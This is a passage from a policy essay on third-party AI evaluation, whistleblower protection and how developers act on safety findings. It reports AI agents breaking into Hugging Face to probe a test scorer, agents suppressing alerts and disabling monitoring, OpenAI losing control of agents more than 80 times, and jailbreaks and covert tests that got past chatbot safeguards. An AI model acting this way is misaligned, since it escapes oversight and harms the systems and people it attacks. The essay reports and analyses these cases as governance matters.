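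The three researchers OpenAI fired each describe a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR but did not tell him what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

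All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said using Signal was against the rules but was not the only reason for the firings. In Wang's case, it said it had no problem with the access itself.

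OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policy each of them broke. The researchers say they never got a written explanation either. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal. A detailed account might also reveal the secrets it was trying to protect. Its concern about model designs is reasonable too, and Anthropic withholds the same kind of information from METR.

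The researchers have some reason to be suspicious. OpenAI fired people who had raised inconvenient safety concerns, and they say the reasons it gave included talking to evaluators it had invited. OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, though he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. But people who raise safety concerns can also break confidentiality rules, so the public evidence doesn't show which side is right.

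Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They asked for answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). No reply is publicly known.

The letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this is right, staff found the weakness early and reported it to people who could have fixed it. A whistleblower law would have helped only if the employees had then been willing to go to the government.

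### Would the law have protected them?

The answer depends on why OpenAI fired the three researchers. It also depends on where they worked, so assume here that Californian law applied.

If OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni for talking to METR and Redwood, SB 53 probably would not protect them, because neither organisation is a government authority, a manager or a colleague. New York's law and the pending federal bill would have the same gap. Korbak could argue that METR was part of OpenAI's own investigation, so talking to it was a kind of internal report. That argument is untested, and SB 53's list of recipients doesn't obviously allow it. A company can therefore invite evaluators and punish an employee for being too frank with them without clearly breaking any of these laws.

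If OpenAI fired them for raising concerns inside the company, they would have a better case. All three worked on safety, so they may have been covered employees, and at least some of their warnings went to senior people. But SB 53 also requires reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They warned about a model design that hides the model's reasoning. Such a design makes many dangers harder to detect, but a court might not consider it a specific danger. The federal bill would be easier to use because it doesn't require a risk of 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

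Wang might also argue that OpenAI fired her for political activity. She had signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development, and California bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control their workers' political activities. A court might treat the letter as political, but she would have to show that OpenAI fired her because of it.

If OpenAI's account is right and the researchers passed secrets to people who weren't allowed to have them, none of these laws would have saved their jobs. The laws may protect someone who gives a model's design to the California attorney general to report a catastrophic risk, but not someone who gives it to a friend at a safety organisation. This distinction makes sense for most secrets, since an attorney general is less likely than a researcher to pass a design to a rival. It works less well when officials don't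 have the expertise to understand the warning.

Both accounts could also be partly true. Under SB 53, an employee must first show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI's vague public statement would not meet that standard. The company would have to show what the researchers did, and a court could compare how it treated other employees who used Signal or had access they no longer needed. The researchers would have to hand over evidence about their own messages, some of which may no longer exist.

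Few employees would rely on such a case when deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may work with auditors. Under a written rule like Anthropic's, which directs employees to share information with METR except in named categories, OpenAI employees would know what they could safely say, though they would not gain a right to sue.

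## What developers and governments do with a finding

Even an evaluator who gets frank answers from a developer's staff and permission to publish depends on others to act on the result. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that AI companies do act. Their Belfer Center study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, found no adequate, publicly credited response from the company to 86% of the significant risks that outsiders had reported.

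Casper also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box audits, so he already had a view on how much access outsiders should have. The result also depends heavily on what he and his colleagues counted as a response.

### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. A report can contain several findings, so they counted each distinct one separately and got 1,120.

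Many findings, such as a report that a model failed every expert-level hacking task, give a company nothing to fix. The researchers classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Relying on those frameworks makes it harder for companies to call the findings trivial, though it may leave out dangers that no framework mentions. The researchers had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them.

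A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to describe it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general promise to improve safety would not count, nor would a real fix that the company announced without mentioning the outsiders who found the problem.

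By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings (14.0%). The researchers also documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### Silent fixes and missing findings

A company may fix a problem without saying so, perhaps to avoid embarrassment or legal liability, or to keep attackers from learning where the weakness was. It may also be unable to say which finding prompted a change, because one round of training can address hundreds of flaws. All of these cases count as non-responses, so 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. Findings from the summer of 2026 also inflate the figure, because companies had little time to respond before the study came out.

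The true share of neglected findings in the sample is below half only if companies fixed at least 65 of the 154 findings without public credit. Uncredited fixes are quite possible for weaknesses in filters, which companies change often. They are less likely for findings that would require withdrawing a model or limiting who can use it, because customers would notice.

The study can also overstate the effect of findings. A company can announce a mitigation that doesn't work, or credit an outsider for a change it had already planned. The study would count either as a response, even though the finding had achieved little.

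The study leaves out unpublished findings, which could bias its result in either direction. A contractor who finds a flaw before release usually reports it privately, so if the developer fixes it and neither side mentions it, the study misses a success. The study also misses failures, because a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to keep an unwelcome finding private and then ignore it.

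Suppose, purely for illustration, that companies did neglect 154 of the 179 published significant findings, and that another 179 were never published. If companies fixed 80% of the unpublished findings, they would have neglected about 53% of the total. If they fixed only 5%, they would have neglected about 91%. The 80% case seems closer to the truth for flaws in safeguards, because a developer that commissions a test before release has a reason to fix the easy problems. For findings that would delay a release, nobody outside the companies has much basis for a guess.

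The study's conclusion holds despite these doubts because it is narrower than the headline number suggests. The researchers say there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The study doesn't establish that developers ignored 86% of the findings.

### A record that would settle it

Measuring how often companies act on findings would require a record of every finding, including unpublished ones. Each record would include the date the company received the finding, the model version, and how serious the finder and the company each thought it was. It would also include what the company changed and when, or why it changed nothing, and what the finder observed when testing again.

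*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes much of this for private verifiers like those the FRONTIER Act would license. A company would document its corrections and its reasons and send them to both the verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system and check that the fix had not caused related problems elsewhere.

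The company and the oversight body would see the full findings. A business that uses the model would see only what is relevant to its own system, without the developer's trade secrets. The scheme would also produce anonymous, combined data on matters such as recurring failures. An oversight body with records like these could publish an industry-wide response rate without revealing how anyone broke a particular safeguard.

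Retesting a model after a fix is more useful when there is an earlier result to compare it with. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report test results from before and after adding safety measures. If a model gives dangerous help in 40% of attempts before a fix and 2% afterwards, the fix worked on that test. Without the earlier result, the 2% could come from a model that never had the skill, and the safeguard might be useless.

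### Findings that led to a change

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products and how the companies had responded. The table adds three cases that those accounts do not cover. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the changes OpenAI announced in the last case.

| Finder | Finding | Change | Timing |
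|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the computers it used | OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report | After release |
| UK AISI | Ways around the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers on some of the attacks | Testing began before release |
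| CAISI and UK AISI | A general jailbreak that encoded harmful requests so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them | Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack | Before release |
| Outside assessors of gpt-oss | Weaknesses in how OpenAI had tried to make the model as dangerous as possible | OpenAI changed its final test procedure | Before release |
| METR | Gaps in Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 and 4.1 carried little risk of sabotage | Anthropic fixed many of the gaps in its report | After release |
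| Hugging Face | The July 2026 break-in | OpenAI promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention | After GPT-5.6 Sol's release, but before that of another model involved |

These cases show that companies sometimes act on outside findings and can do so quickly. They aren't evidence of how often this happens, because the companies themselves chose to publicize most of them.

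In each case, the outsiders had found a weakness in a filter, a test, a sandbox or something else the company could repair without giving up the model. None of them persuaded a company to hold back a model because it was too capable. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Mythos Preview and Astra mainly because of their own tests. Outsiders usually get a model too late to make such a finding first, and a restriction costs a company far more than a patch does.

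### Who decides how bad it is

When a finder thinks a result is serious and the developer disagrees, the developer normally decides. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how a company's internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. The developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release, and outside assessments "complement" that judgement. OpenAI similarly says outside evaluations provide "additional evidence" for claims about its models.

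Outsiders supply only a minority of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* tried to trace every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it. Of the 519 it could trace, developers ran 68% themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

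An evaluator who cannot persuade the developer can try to publish the finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the two may then disagree about which findings belong in the public summary, and that this can delay the summary or remove context readers need. If the agreement lets the developer withdraw, the public may learn only that a review took place. The paper points out that publishing detailed reports with the evaluator's recommendations and the developer's response lets readers judge whether the response is adequate.

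In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They didn't need the companies' permission. They randomly assigned two products to a plan for a mass-casualty bombing and two to a plan for an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators met some resistance from all four, such as refusals and account suspensions, but still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. They concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable.

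The companies replied in writing. Anthropic said that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between products, and GAO agreed. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from. The question was reasonable because the investigators had also used other sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use.

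The two sides were partly arguing about different things. One success shows that somebody can get past a safeguard, so the small number of trials doesn't weaken that finding much. But GAO had no comparison group working without the chatbots, so its report is much weaker evidence of uplift.

GAO could not order the companies to change anything. The companies described their work on stronger safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, said the committee she will chair would examine AI risks to homeland security in one of its first hearings. The report became public on 18 November, about six months after the tests.

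*why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the burden of proof in disputes like this should fall on the companies. At present they may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous, even though UK AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. Drug law already places the burden on manufacturers, who must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

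The essay is right about whose position prevails at present when the evidence is inconclusive. But tests can't rule out every dangerous failure, so a strict version of the rule would stop most releases of frontier models, which some people would welcome. A milder version would require a company to keep extra safeguards in place until it resolved a serious finding, much as Anthropic chose to do with Claude Opus 4.

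### What happens after an air crash

Civil aviation has a procedure for disagreements between the people who find a danger and the people who can act on it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and aircraft makers. The NTSB issues recommendations, many of them to the FAA, but can't order anyone to make changes.

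When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, federal law gives the Secretary 90 days to answer in writing. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then judges whether the answer is acceptable and publicly tracks the recommendation until it closes the case.

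The FAA can turn a finding into a binding order. If it decides that a type of aircraft has an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which tells owners what to inspect or repair and by when. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply.

Neither Britain nor the United States has a rule like the NTSB's for AI. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to respond by a set date to UK AISI's September report on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, saying whether it would retrain the model, restrict it or leave it alone. UK AISI could then have repeated the test and reported publicly whether the attacks had become rarer. OpenAI may have done some of this voluntarily, but neither country's law required it to respond.

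A 90-day limit would be too long for many AI findings, because open models may have the same capability within months. OpenAI took one business day to fix the flaws CAISI found. This suggests that a company could at least acknowledge a serious finding and impose a temporary restriction within days, though retraining a model would take longer.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation and clinical research as useful but imperfect models for AI. It warns that AI capabilities change quickly, and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. After a crash, everyone accepts that something went wrong, but a report about a dangerous AI capability usually concerns harm that hasn't happened, so companies would probably dispute its severity more often. A regulator also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded,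 the way it can ground an aircraft.

These are reasons to adjust the deadlines and the tests, but there is still a case for requiring an answer. The Belfer Center study also compares AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that penalties would matter too, since honest auditors there reported to a regulator that could close a factory.

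### California's lawsuit

Without such a system, American officials have had to use general powers to respond to AI findings. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The coalition relied partly on an interim technical report in which Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker (Coalition of state attorneys general, 2026).

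The letter also said that the agents had broken in to steal an answer key. Three weeks later, METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scorer worked. The states had good reason to demand answers quickly, but officials who act on an early report may have to revise what they think happened.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which cover businesses of every kind. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about this. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

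The case relies partly on outside findings. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, which the state cites as evidence of poor monitoring. The state also says that "OpenAI and third parties" have since identified similar attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that these include break-ins to software repositories and government databases. It also reports the allegation that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI both published that number on the same day, so its use doesn't show that the state relied on METR's investigation.

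Much of the most damaging evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The complaint says the company admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than the company had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. The state, which has subpoena powers, complains that OpenAI still refuses to give details of most of the incidents.

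California's lawsuit also uses OpenAI's publications against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint cites that report and a later OpenAI research paper on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

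This could make companies more reluctant to publish such findings. A rival developer's lawyer who reads the complaint might well advise saying less. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem, and European rules generally bar authorities from using incident reports to assign blame. Mandatory reporting would also help, because keeping quiet would then carry a legal risk as well. California can reply that OpenAI's openness was selective, since the company had not told the public about all 80 cases.

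The state wants an injunction, the profits from any unlawful conduct, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total up to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. An injunction would probably matter more, because OpenAI would have to change how it tests its models and a judge could punish it for failing to comply. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.
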